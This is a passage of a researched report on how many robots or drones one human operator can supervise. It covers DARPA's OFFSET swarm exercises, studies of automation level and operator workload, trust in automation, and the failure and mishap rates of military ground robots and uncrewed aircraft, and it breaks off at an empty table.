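The number also depends on what the operator has to do. Porat and colleagues, who worked with experienced military operators, found that one person could supervise up to 15 simulated aircraft when only monitoring their health, but no more than three when also managing the missions and cameras. The health display marked suspicious readings in orange or red, which made checking much quicker than with a paper list.

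Porat and colleagues compared one operator with a team in charge of the same number of vehicles, and the team usually did better. A single operator seemed to do better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team had to spend effort on coordination. The researchers shifted from asking how many aircraft one operator could control to asking how to divide missions among several operators and aircraft.

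Researchers have disagreed about whether one person should control several aircraft at all. Hancock and colleagues called multi-aircraft control "an instance of what design can do, not what design should do". John Senders replied that it was both useful and practical with suitable controls and displays. The experiments support Senders for small numbers of aircraft, but they don't show that assigning more aircraft to each operator makes a mission more successful.

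### Calling plays

An operator supervising a hundred robots cannot give orders to each one, but can call a "play" for a whole group, as a leader does in team sports, and let the robots work out their own movements. Military programmes usually call these ready-made routines tactics.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the US defence company Northrop Grumman in which the operator gives orders by sketching on a map. An "overhead scan" takes one order, whether it needs three aircraft or 30. The software divides the area into regions and sends aircraft to them. Each aircraft then works out its position, plans a path and avoids obstacles using its own programs.

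This changes how the operator's effort grows with the size of the fleet. If every robot needs its own orders, twice as many robots take twice as much effort. Effort can grow even faster when the operator has to coordinate the robots by hand. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two robots push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. With a good tactic, the operator's effort hardly grows as robots are added.

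The fan-out formula can then apply to groups of robots. If a group of 20 needs no more attention than the single robot in the first example, an operator can manage five groups, or 100 robots. But this works only if individual robots rarely need help. If each of the 100 robots needs 30 seconds of individual help once an hour, the operator will spend 50 minutes of every hour helping individual robots.

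### OFFSET at Fort Campbell

DARPA tested this approach in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which held six field exercises in mock towns at US military training sites. Teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman built the swarms. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, from 3 to 19 November 2021.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon team's commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They answer "Yes!", though all three came from organisations on that team. The mission was for a swarm of small wheeled robots and quadcopters to search a town for information, find an important target and secure it.

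The commander worked in an upstairs room and couldn't see the swarm. A virtual-reality headset displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the vehicles and everything they had found. The commander could point a hand controller at a building and choose a tactic called "Surveil". Software then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander started each phase with a signal. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, the study's lead author, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

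Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the system since 2017 and used its virtual-reality controls for three to eight hours a week. The team completed 20 shifts at Fort Campbell, and the researchers measured workload in 12 of them. On 11 November it rained, so the team worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The table lists the 12 shifts. It gives the number of vehicles assigned to each shift, not the number moving at any one time, and "up to" marks shifts in which the number assigned changed. The last column gives the share of workload estimates that counted as overload.

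| Shift (November 2021) | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 0 | up to 93 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
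| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Many of the assigned vehicles never set off. On the 16th, when visitors came to watch, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The count reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. On the afternoon of the 18th, the team assigned 190 vehicles and deployed 110, with both commanders working at once. In these two shifts, the claim of 100 robots depends on counting simulated vehicles or having a second commander.

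The software handled real and simulated vehicles in the same way, so the difference mattered little for giving orders. It mattered more when something went wrong, because simulated vehicles couldn't block one another's paths or fall out of the sky.

Taranta and colleagues at Northrop Grumman reported a larger number of real machines, with one user controlling 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots (174 in total) in November 2021. An earlier project with the same programme manager had needed two people to control 50 aircraft.

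### How overloaded were the commanders?

The Raytheon team's commanders wore sensors that measured their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a meter recorded background noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

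The same paper's abstract says the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are accurate, because the commanders' estimates crossed it in eight of the 12 shifts, but usually briefly. At one estimate every five seconds, 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes, and the longest unbroken stretch lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

A commander whose workload is manageable on average can still be overloaded when the robots most need help. While the visitors were watching on the 16th, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload. The team had launched as many vehicles as it could, and the vehicles got in one another's way. The commander would normally have let them resolve this themselves, but gave extra orders to get them moving sooner. The longest stretch of overload came the next day, as the team struggled with a failing radio network. Later in that shift,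 quadcopters began to fall out of the air, probably because of the wind, and the commander tried to call the rest back.

The number of vehicles did not predict workload well. The highest rate of overload occurred during a shift in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles, but the next shift had the same number and no overload. The largest swarm also produced no overload, but the two commanders had divided the area between them, and the researchers measured only one commander's workload.

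Both commanders said they found it hard to choose vehicles one by one when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. In one shift, the software was assigning real and simulated vehicles to the same tactics, and a commander had to pick out only the simulated quadcopters. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people on the ground. The same commander later said, "We were flying blind," about giving orders while position reports were half a minute or more behind.

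The workload estimates have serious weaknesses. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of a different task. The visual score therefore stayed the same however much a commander had to look at, although one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. Stress also seems to have raised some estimates by speeding up the commanders' heartbeat and breathing. The rises and falls within a shift, which often matched what the commander was doing, are therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 3.1%.

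### Tags and helpers

The mission was easier than a real one because the vehicles didn't have to recognise people or bombs. DARPA marked everything of interest with AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read easily. Each vehicle looked up the tag's number to determine whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy or an explosive device. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system would make more mistakes if it had to recognise real objects, which could add to the commander's workload.

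Commanders would also have had trouble checking those mistakes. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no contact at all.

The commander also had plenty of help. The quadcopters' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so people had to keep changing them. Others watched for safety hazards or ran the network and the software that assigned vehicles. Under the exercise's rules, some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, and someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the aircraft.

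Northrop Grumman's team divided the work into five roles, based on how much one person could handle. A commander planned the mission, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer monitored the network and the vehicles' health. A field operations officer managed launches, recovery and safety, and support staff did the physical work. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for support staff to fall as the technology matures. In 2021, though, "one user" counted only the person giving orders to the swarm, and other people were still needed to run it.

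### Giving orders and correcting mistakes

OFFSET showed that one person can give orders to dozens of real vehicles, and to as many as 174 by Northrop Grumman's count. But a person can understand and correct the situations of far fewer vehicles. When a vehicle got stuck, the commander could order a "Nudge", which moved it a set distance before it planned a new path. This worked even if the commander understood little about the problem. To disable some targets, however, the commander had to place a ground robot within about two feet (60 centimetres) of them, allowing for errors in the map and in satellite positioning. One commander called this "painstaking", and it left little attention for the rest of the swarm.

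The other vehicles could wait in the meantime with little harm. A ground robot stood still when it finished its task, and an aircraft flew back to the launch area. Neutralised vehicles also withdrew by themselves. An operator can supervise many more robots if each one stops or returns safely when it needs help than if it keeps driving in the wrong direction.

Tactics don't speed up decisions that need a person's judgment. If an operator takes 20 seconds to check a target before approving an attack, they can approve three attacks a minute, whether the swarm has ten robots or a hundred. A larger swarm will find targets faster, so the queue of targets to check will grow unless more people share the checking or each check gets shorter.

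### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is developing software to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in several domains, such as air, land and sea. The Pentagon announced progress on the programme on 19 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the programme opened a challenge to industry on 13 January 2026 for market-ready software that worked with any make of vehicle and helped operators "task, manage and understand" their fleets. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems, said the new capabilities would cut operators' workload.

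Companies were making similar promises by 2007, when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noted that Lockheed Martin had a prototype station from which one person could control several aircraft and ground vehicles, and that Raytheon was advertising a station for several aircraft. They also noted that nearly all the studies they reviewed had used identical vehicles rather than mixed fleets.

Mixed fleets make it harder to decide which machine to help next. If an aircraft is low on fuel and a ground robot is blocking a road, handling them in the order their alerts arrived may be a mistake. The operator also has to switch between machines that move, fail and report in different ways. Nehme and Cummings simulated such fleets and found that the effect on performance depended heavily on how busy the operator became. A mixed fleet could outperform a uniform one if its machines needed less attention. A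 test of the Orchestrator should therefore record how many vehicles needed help, how long they waited and how many problems the operator missed, as well as how many vehicles received orders.

The Pentagon wants the software partly so that its forces can use cheap, "consumable" drones in large numbers. Using such drones could by itself raise the fan-out, because operators don't have to spend time rescuing drones they can do without. An operator can abandon a scouting drone with a failing motor with little loss, but someone still has to notice and stop an armed drone that is heading for the wrong vehicle.

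## Does more autonomy lower the operator's workload, and at what price?

An operator can look after several robots only if supervising a robot takes less effort than driving it. Researchers test this by giving people the same job several times and changing how much of it the computer does. Workload often falls as the computer does more, but operators may then perform worse when the automation fails and they have to take over.

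### A convoy with and without help

The US Army Research Laboratory developed RoboLeader, software that manages a group of robots so that the operator doesn't have to direct each one. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested it with 30 people in a simulator. Each person led a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and a ground robot through a town. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when they met a hazard or received new intelligence. They also watched video of their surroundings and clicked on any armed civilian or vehicle.

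Each participant did three missions, one at each level of automation. At the manual level, they had no help. At the semi-autonomous level, RoboLeader kept the vehicles spaced. At the level the researchers called fully autonomous, it also suggested new routes, which the participant could accept, change or reject. Even at that level, the automation of route selection reached only level 5 on the ten-level scale.

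| Average result | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index, 0–100) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |

Workload fell by 31% from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest. Automatic spacing accounted for almost two-thirds of that drop and for all of the improvement in finding targets. With RoboLeader's help, people gave some of their spare attention to the camera views, which eye tracking showed they looked at more often and for longer. The differences in awareness were not statistically significant.

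The effect of automation varied with the operator's spatial orientation, which the averages don't show. Wright and colleagues split the operators in half by their scores on a test of this ability. The weaker half found more targets with each increase in automation, while the stronger half did best at the semi-autonomous level and worse at the highest, though still better than with no help. In the manual missions, the stronger half answered 84% of the awareness questions correctly and the weaker half 57%. With RoboLeader, the weaker half scored nearly as well as the stronger half, whose scores did not improve.

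People who are good at keeping their bearings may gain little from route suggestions, and may follow events less closely once they get them. Each half had only 15 people, so that explanation needs testing with a larger group. The experiment varied how much RoboLeader did but not how reliably, so it can't show what happens when such help is wrong.

### When the automation stops

In an experiment published in 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley had people control a simulated remote robot at several levels of automation. Sometimes the automation failed and people had to continue by hand. Higher levels of automation lowered workload and somewhat improved performance in normal operation, but people at those levels had poorer situation awareness and performed worse after a failure.

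A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues included this experiment and 17 others. Because the experiments measured such different things, the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. For each experiment it calculated Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of automation levels in which the more automated one scored higher, and $D$ is the number in which it scored lower. If an experiment compares three levels and workload falls at each step, all three pairs count towards $D$ and $\tau$ is −1. $\tau$ shows how consistently a measure rises or falls with automation, but not how large the change is.

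| Measure | Kaber, Onal and Endsley | Average of all experiments with data | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | +0.32 | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after a failure | −0.41 | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.78 | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.63 | −0.29 | 11 |

The evidence that automation improves normal performance is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers workload. Of the 12 experiments that asked people about their workload, six found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found a strong rise. The average effect fell just short of statistical significance.

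The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off became much sharper when automation went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing actions. In those experiments, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. This figure calls for caution because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both by the same group of researchers in Berlin. The idea is still plausible, because an operator who has only been approving decisions may not know why the robot is where it is, as one who had been making them would.

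Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably but doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers should study real settings and derive principles from those studies. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, which gives this doubt some support. A soldier with years of practice might recover from a failure much better than a student, but someone who has supervised for years without driving might recover worse. Short experiments can't measure the effect of those years of supervising.

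### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make an operator's job harder. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, was mainly about industrial plants, but the argument applies to any machine that a person supervises.

A designer may automate a job because people are slow or make mistakes. If the designer can't work out how to automate all of it, the operator keeps whatever is left, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

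Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult. If the computer makes decisions faster or uses more data than a person can, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

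Taking over is also difficult because manual skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fade without practice. The operator also lacks a picture of recent events, and may have only seconds to form one after the automation fails. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than normal when they have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

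Suppose a supervised truck is travelling at 40 km/h when its navigation software loses track of the road at a bend. If the operator takes eight seconds to look at the right screen, understand the problem and start steering, the truck will have travelled almost 90 metres, whereas an operator who had been driving all along would have seen the bend coming.

Bainbridge's warning applies less to a robot that can stop and wait. A chemical reaction or an aircraft in flight continues while the operator thinks, but a tracked robot on level ground can stand still. Unless it has stopped under fire, its operator can take a minute to look around before touching the joystick. Operators who drive their robots for part of every job also stay in practice. The warning therefore applies most to fast machines, to aircraft, and to robots so reliable that their operators almost never drive them.

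### Trusting too much or too little

Automation can also give bad advice while seeming to work normally. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them. The others recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the top three or naming the best one.

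When the software was right, recommendations helped people more than facts did and also sped up decisions. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply for people given recommendations, but not for those given only facts, who still had to weigh the choices themselves. An air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury had found much the same in 1990.

The drop was greater when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. People check less carefully when mistakes are rare, so improving the software reduces the number of bad recommendations but can make operators more likely to accept each one.

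Operators can't solve this by checking everything, because then they do the robot's work as well as their own. Checking is worth the effort if

$$pL > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the robot is wrong, $L$ is the cost of letting the mistake through, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a robot chooses a bad grip on a door handle once in 50 tries, and each bad grip wastes a minute. Skipping the check costs 1.2 seconds per door on average, so a five-second check isn't worthwhile. If the same robot were choosing a target and were wrong equally often, the operator would have to check every time.

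Operators who trust the robot too much underestimate $p$ and miss mistakes, while those who trust it too little overestimate $p$ and spend time on needless checks or switch the automation off. Either error can last a long time because operators rarely learn the true value of $p$. They may not discover the mistakes if they never check, and they never see the robot succeed if they always drive by hand.

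### Displays, training and explanations

As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. For a robot unit, this could mean driving the robot home by hand after a supervised mission. This takes little effort and keeps up steering skill, but an uneventful drive home doesn't teach operators to diagnose a fault.

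Instructors can let operators practise for faults by making the automation fail during training. Other research has found that experiencing failures in training changes how people use automation. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people this way, so a well-trained crew may perform better than their participants did.

Better displays might also help an operator stay aware of what the automation is doing. The meta-analysis found no sign that they reduced the effect of failures, but it included too few experiments to rule out such a benefit.

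A newer proposal is to have the software explain its decisions. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tried this with search drones that change their behaviour without the operator's approval. For example, if a drone's camera detects mist, the drone flies lower and slower, and the operator's screen shows the reason.

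The researchers showed recorded missions to 26 students familiar with drones. In some missions, a drone made a mistake, such as starting to follow a ball it had mistaken for a person. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The explanations gave them more to read when they had the least time.

In the revised design, the full explanation appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a set threshold. The explanation box also included the video frames behind the decision, so the operator could check it without searching the screen. Above the threshold, only a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own decision. Showing fewer explanations reduces reading, but it relies on the drone's confidence being low when its decision is wrong. If a drone identifies a ball as a person with high confidence, the operator sees only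 the border.

Showing the operator the drone's evidence seems more useful than describing its reasoning. If the drone mistakes a ball for a person, a picture of the ball lets the operator spot the mistake quickly, whereas a sentence saying that the drone has found a person may only make the operator more confident in it.

### Help that comes and goes

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's bad effects to designers fixing its type and level in advance. An operator may then get unneeded help when little is happening and too little help in a crisis. Adaptive automation instead gives more help as workload rises and less as it falls. This should prevent overload and keep the operator in practice by returning work to them when they have time for it.

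The system needs a trigger that tells it when to help. Parasuraman and colleagues describe four basic kinds, which designers can also combine.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The start of an attack run switches on all of an aircraft's defences | Works only for events that planners foresaw, and ignores how the operator is coping |
| Performance | The operator misses too many changes on the map | Can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to measure |
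| Physiology | Heart rate or pupil size suggests overload | Fast, but unproven in rough field conditions |
| Model of the operator | A forecast indicates that the next stage will be too busy | Treats all operators alike |

Hilburn and colleagues studied military air traffic controllers using software that advised them on how aircraft should descend. The controllers' pupils and heartbeat indicated a lower workload when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always available. Advice takes effort to read, so it can be a burden when the controller already knows what to do.

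Parasuraman and colleagues also tested adaptive help for people controlling several uncrewed vehicles. Participants identified targets from a simulated aircraft, rerouted a ground robot when it met an obstacle, answered radio messages, and had to notice when symbols changed on a map. In one condition they had no help. In another, software took over identifying the targets at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

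Fixed and adaptive help both lowered workload compared with no help. Operators also did better on map changes and on questions about enemy threats with adaptive help than with fixed help, so the added benefit of adaptation was mainly better awareness. The threat questions are stronger evidence of this because the map changes were used both to trigger the adaptation and as part of the test.

When software takes over tasks and returns them automatically, the operator may not know which tasks they are responsible for. For example, software might take over a robot's steering while the operator is busy with the radio, then return it when the radio goes quiet. If the operator misses the change, nobody is steering. Control can also switch back and forth if the software starts and stops helping at the same level of operator performance. The help raises performance above that level, so the software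 stops helping and performance drops again. Engineers can reduce this switching by setting a higher threshold for ending help than for starting it.

Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that users may not be able to predict what an adaptive system will do. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation meant to reduce workload may increase it. Except in emergencies that threaten the crew's safety, they recommend that early systems ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that they will take over unless the operator objects. Asking permission preserves the operator's authority but gives an overloaded person another decision to make.

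### Who should switch?

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), a study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, compared letting the robot decide when to switch control modes with letting the operator decide. People moved a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task, alternating between driving the robot and monitoring it remotely. They worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload when the robot initiated the switches, but they reported better situation awareness when they initiated the switches themselves. These awareness ratings may not match how well people knew where the robot was.

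Deciding when to switch also took effort in the maze experiment by Chiou and colleagues, where operators finished fastest when they could switch between using a joystick and setting destinations. They rated their workload at 41.4 when they could switch, 35.2 when they could only set destinations and 47.8 when they could only use the joystick. Many found switching more stressful than leaving the robot to navigate, but also more fun, and strongly preferred it. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017) describes one operator who switched 37 times, taking over briefly wherever he thought the robot was handling a corner badly.

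Chiou also built a system in which either the person or the robot could switch modes. Its software compared the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed a good planner would expect, and changed the mode if the robot fell too far behind. In a simulation, people did better on the main task with this system than when only the person or only the robot could switch. As in the Bar-Ilan study, they found robot-initiated switching easier than switching modes themselves.

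Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, report that experiment and another with a real robot. They conclude that letting the operator switch modes gives better navigation results than a single mode such as pure teleoperation, which makes a fairly strong case for operator switching. Whether the robot should also be able to switch depends on whether some loss of operator awareness is acceptable, which is more likely in an empty corridor than near people or explosives.

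### When workload falls, changes or rises

Workload falls most clearly when a robot takes over a continuous, fiddly task and the operator can easily see whether the task has succeeded. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), for example, ten people rated their workload at 61.7 out of 100 when they controlled a drilling robot directly and 32.9 when it worked semi-autonomously. Their ratings improved on all six parts of the questionnaire, including frustration and how well they thought they had done.

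Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, compared direct control with simple commands in a virtual-reality game based on herding sheep. Players had to get a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen using a robot "sheepdog". They either steered it with a joystick or gave it commands to circle left, circle right, drive the flock or stop. On "drive", the software sent the sheepdog towards a point behind the flock:

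$$P = C - (R+d)\,\hat{u}$$

Here $C$ is the centre of the flock, $R$ is the distance from $C$ to the flock's farthest edge, $d$ is a safety gap, and $\hat{u}$ is the direction from the flock to the pen. The software recalculated the point as the animals moved, so the player did not have to keep judging angles and distances. Players herded better with the commands than with the joystick and reported a lower workload.

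In other cases, the workload changes in kind but doesn't fall. A supervisor who no longer steers may spend the time watching, which is less manual work but still takes attention. In Chiou and colleagues' maze, operators also had to compare pictures of rotated objects. A set of pictures took them 33 seconds without a robot to look after and 39 to 42 seconds with one. The time didn't differ significantly between joystick control and setting destinations, even though people rated setting destinations as easier. Being responsible for the robot seems to have taken up some of their attention. Research on cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some studies found partly automated driving worse for mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

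Workload rises when the automation needs the most attention at the busiest time. Pilots have long had this problem with flight computers, which they may have to reprogram in the last minutes of a descent if air traffic control changes the runway. An operator has the same problem if a blocked road forces them to enter new routes for several robots at once. OFFSET's commanders were also most overloaded when their vehicles got into difficulty.

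Workload can also rise if commanders give more robots to an operator who has time to spare, since the extra work may cancel out the benefit of automation. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), which examined 53 publications for Canada's defence department, found that more vehicles generally meant a higher workload and poorer awareness. Automation and better displays only partly offset these effects.

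Taking robots away from an operator may not reduce their workload immediately. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people supervised simulated drone swarms that grew and shrank. After a swarm shrank, their workload was generally at least as high as with a constant swarm of the smaller size. The study's term for this is "workload residue". After a swarm grew, their workload was generally no higher than with a constant swarm of the larger size. A commander who reassigns some of the robots only once an operator is overloaded may therefore be acting too late.

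## How often do military robots fail, and does supervision change what fails?

Supervisory control makes a robot more reliable only if it prevents more failures than it adds. An operator with less to do should make fewer mistakes, but the computers and sensors that take over the work can also fail. Motors and batteries wear out under either kind of control.

### Adding up the failures

A robot's failure rate, $\lambda$, is its average number of failures per hour of operation. If any one of several faults is enough to stop the robot, their rates add:

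$$\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \dots$$

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours, which equals $1/\lambda$.

Suppose a robot under direct control has 0.05 hardware failures an hour, and its operator makes 0.02 errors an hour that stop it. Engineers add computers and sensors so that the operator can supervise the robot instead of driving it. The new equipment fails 0.01 times an hour but cuts these operator errors to 0.005 an hour.

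| Failures per hour | Direct control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Original hardware | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Added computers and sensors | none | 0.01 |
| Operator errors | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.065 |
| MTBF | 14.3 hours | 15.4 hours |

The operator makes a quarter as many errors, but the total failure rate falls by only 7% because most failures had other causes. If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of completing a $t$-hour mission without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For a four-hour mission, that chance rises from 76% to 77%. Halving the original robot's hardware failures would have helped far more, raising its MTBF to 22 hours. If the new equipment failed more than 0.015 times an hour, the robot would be less reliable than before.

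Availability, the share of time in which a machine is fit for use, also depends on the mean time to repair (MTTR):

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

If a repair takes 10 hours on average, supervision raises the robot's availability from 59% to 61%. But if faults in the new electronics are hard to trace and raise the average repair time to 12 hours, availability drops to 56%, even though the robot fails less often.

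These sums count all failures equally, even though a blown fuse may only delay the robot by a few minutes and a wrong turn on a bridge may mean losing it entirely. Supervision that prevents the worst accidents can be useful even if the total hardly changes.

### Ground robots in the early 2000s

Real ground robots were once less reliable than the invented one. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covers two years of failure data on 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers. The mean time between failures averaged eight hours, and availability was below 50%. The vehicle itself was the largest source of failures among robots working in the field, at 42%, while the control system accounted for 29% of failures.

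Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, extended the data to 15 robots and three years. The mean time between failures had tripled to 24 hours, but availability had risen only to 54%. By the availability formula, the earlier figures imply an average repair time of at least a little over eight hours, and the new ones imply about 20 hours. The robots were apparently failing less often but staying out of action longer each time. The researchers warned against using the averages to predict future failures because the times varied so widely.

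*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), a broader review, drew on ten studies of robots in military use or in urban search and rescue. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and eight were field tests by an office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The mean time between failures in the field was between 6 and 20 hours. In one of the tests, robots failed 35 times in 32 days.

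The main cause of failure differed between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings. In another, 54% were in the control system. Common problems included unstable control systems, vehicles built for a narrow range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video. Supervision would have helped with the radio range and bandwidth problems, since a supervised robot can work over a weaker link. It would not have helped a vehicle that couldn't handle the terrain, and the extra software could have made an unstable control system worse.

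In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) examined 44 failures and found that the human ones were more often slips than mistakes. A slip is a wrong action with the right intention, such as pushing the joystick the wrong way, whereas a mistake is a wrong intention, such as choosing a staircase the robot can't climb. Supervision should prevent many slips because the operator makes fewer movements, but operators can still make mistakes because they still choose where the robot goes.

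All these figures are more than 20 years old and describe a small number of robots, so they are a poor guide to the machines now in Ukraine. The Ukrainian officer who said that four out of five ground robots fail to arrive in some conditions was counting robots destroyed by Russian drones, so his figure is not comparable with the older ones. Breakdowns alone would give a much lower figure. Even with the old MTBF of six to 20 hours, a robot would break down on 10% to 28% of two-hour trips. To judge whether better automation would save robots, an army would have to record separately how many broke down, got stuck, lost their link or came under fire.

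### Crash rates in the air

The US armed forces count aircraft mishaps and sort them into classes by severity. Class A, the most serious, now means damage of at least $2.5 million, a destroyed aircraft, a death or a permanent total disability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The usual measure is the number of mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. It isn't comparable with the MTBF of a ground robot, because an aircraft that gets home with a failed generator has broken down without having a Class A mishap.

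The Pentagon estimated in 2001 that uncrewed aircraft had 10 to 100 times the accident rate of crewed aircraft (Manning, Rash and colleagues, *The Role of Human Causal Factors*, 2004). The mishap rate of the Predator, a surveillance aircraft that the Air Force later armed with missiles, peaked at more than 40 per 100,000 flight hours, according to Flight International. By March 2009 the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps (Route Fifty, *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, 2009).

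Some of that was normal for a new aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, object to a common comparison in which the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours over five years but only 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. By the end of those five years, the Predator fleet had flown about 141,000 hours and the A-10 fleet more than four million. Mishap rates usually fall as a fleet builds up hours, so a fair comparison looks at both aircraft at the same stage. Air Force researchers compared the Predator with the F-16 fighter this way and found that the Predator, by then at 32 mishaps per 100,000 hours, had matched the F-16's early record.

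The Army's Hunter improved even more. According to Pentagon figures, its mishap rate fell from 255 per 100,000 hours before 1996 to 16 in the years after, even though a person still landed it by hand.

Recent rates are far lower. The Air Force figures below come from the Air Force Times article *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The Army figures come from the *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) by the Army's Combat Readiness Center (USACRC). They cover only one uncrewed aircraft type, the Gray Eagle, which is the Army's version of the Predator.

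| Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Uncrewed | Crewed |
|---|---|---|
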